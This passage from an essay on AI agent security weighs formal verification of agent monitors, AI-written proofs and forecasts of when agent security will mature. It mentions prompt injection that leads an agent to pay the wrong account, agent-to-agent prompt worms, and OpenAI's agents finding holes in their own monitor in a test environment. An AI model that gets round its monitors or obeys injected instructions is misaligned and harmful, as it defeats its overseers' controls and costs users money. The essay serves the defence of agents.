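For agents, easier proofs should help most with parts that stay the same from one request to the next, such as CaMeL's interpreter or the check that FIDES runs before each tool call. A small team could plausibly verify one of these in months and repair the proof after each update. Easier proofs would help much less with the policy, because a verified interpreter will enforce whatever payment rule it is given, even a bad one. Someone still has to turn the office manager's request into rules that block account B and allow account A, and do it again for the next request.

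### Rewriting old code

AI may also shorten the stage that delayed the fix for buffer overflows. After finishing their proof in the proof checker Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to translate the whole development to Lean, another proof checker. The translation needed far less supervision than the original work, and the new version was about half as long and took about a fifth of the time to check. Old programs seldom have anything as thorough as a proof checker to confirm that a translation is correct, so moving them to a safer language such as Rust would need more testing.

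Adding a monitor to an existing agent is a similar job. Programmers have to send every tool call through one gate and label what each tool returns. Such work on a large operating system once took years, but today the programming may take weeks. The company would still have to decide whether its customers will accept an agent that completes fewer tasks.

### Which kind of work sets the pace

Faster coding does not guarantee faster releases, because code still has to pass through review, testing and decisions about what to ship.

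The forecast depends on which speedup applies. Suppose, for illustration, that AI made coding 2.8 times as fast but releases only 1.3 times as fast. If the 11 years from design principle to criteria shrank in line with coding, criteria would arrive 3.9 years after CaMeL, in early 2029. If they shrank in line with releases, the gap would be 8.5 years and criteria would arrive in the second half of 2033. But faster coding and releases might not make officials write standards any faster.

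Attackers have AI too, and they don't need anyone's approval to release an attack. Anthropic writes that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software. A good test result can also stop being valid when a better attacker appears, even if the model hasn't changed, as happened with the stronger version of Shade. A rating for resistance to prompt injection could therefore be out of date before the evaluator publishes it.

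Ratings for monitors should last longer, because a rule against paying unknown accounts does not get weaker when attackers write better emails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that if the enforcement works and stays the same, narrowing the list of permitted actions keeps every earlier ban in place. Retraining a model does not guarantee this. But the paper takes seriously the objection that more capable agents will find holes in the monitor itself, as OpenAI's agents did in their test environment. It attributes that incident to incomplete enforcement and acknowledges that complete enforcement is hard to build around large shared services.

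Products may also change faster than evaluators can follow. The NRL charts show computing moving from large time-sharing machines to networked workstations while the high-security projects were still under way. Anthropic published safety reports for two new Claude models three weeks apart in 2026. A proof that agents can repair in 35 minutes would keep up with that pace if the monitor's code were the only thing that changed. It would not help an evaluator who had tested an email agent if the new version also has a memory and starts other agents.

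### Forecasts that the history will repeat faster

Several writers have predicted that agents will repeat the history of computer security on a shorter schedule. The blog post *Agentic AI Security* compares prompt injection to the "real mode" of early Intel processors, in which any program could overwrite any part of memory. It says agents are in their "DOS Mode", named after the operating system of early personal computers, and predicts that old threats will return in the same order. One would be a worm that spreads between agents through prompts once enough agents are connected.

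The comparison with early computers explains well why filters keep failing, since agents have no boundary between commands and data, but it is a poor argument that agents will be secured quickly. Intel added memory protection to its processors in 1982, but Microsoft's main Windows versions for home users were still built around DOS until Windows XP replaced them in 2001. The post doesn't estimate how long each stage will take for agents or explain why the stages should be shorter this time. Borrowed designs and AI-written code could plausibly shorten them, though they mostly speed up research and programming.

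*The Security Evolution of Core Technologies* makes a more general argument from personal computers, email, websites, messaging and search engines. Each began with little protection, attracted attacks as it grew, and then gained defences because it would otherwise have become unusable. This is a fair reason to expect agent security to improve, but all of the examples are technologies that survived, so they cannot show how often the pattern fails. The defences can also be incomplete. People still fall for fraudulent emails every day, even though email senders and servers now have much better protection.

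*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) argues that agent software is reaching the point at which operating systems went from functional to trustworthy. Its example of a functional system is a 1975 version of Unix, and its examples of trustworthy ones are SELinux and seL4. SELinux arrived 25 years after that version of Unix and seL4 34 years after it, so the comparison offers little support for a quick transition.

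Agent developers can copy only some of their solutions from early computer security. Li and colleagues separate old attacks with new names from five agent problems that have no counterpart in operating systems. Developers can look up what worked against the old attacks, but the historical dates give no guidance on how long the other five problems will take to solve, because nobody has solved them before.

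If prompt injection never goes away, as OpenAI has warned, agent security in routine use will mean monitors that make a successful injection mostly harmless. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* is more hopeful, suggesting that AI-written proofs could end the race to patch software. Galois sells formal methods, but the results of 2026 have strengthened its case for ordinary code. The case does not extend to the model inside an agent, because nobody has written a specification of which instructions the model should follow that could support such a proof.

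The most carefully argued forecast is about software proofs rather than agents. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs, and expected AI to make them mainstream. He wrote that companies had avoided proofs because they cost more than the bugs they would prevent. Within a year, agents had made proofs much less expensive, much as he expected.

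But Kleppmann also pointed out that users bear much of the cost of bugs, and cheaper proofs do not change that. If an agent pays account B, the office loses $480 and the agent's maker may lose nothing. The maker then has little reason to spend even $3,000 on a verified monitor if the monitor makes its agent refuse tasks that a rival's agent will do.
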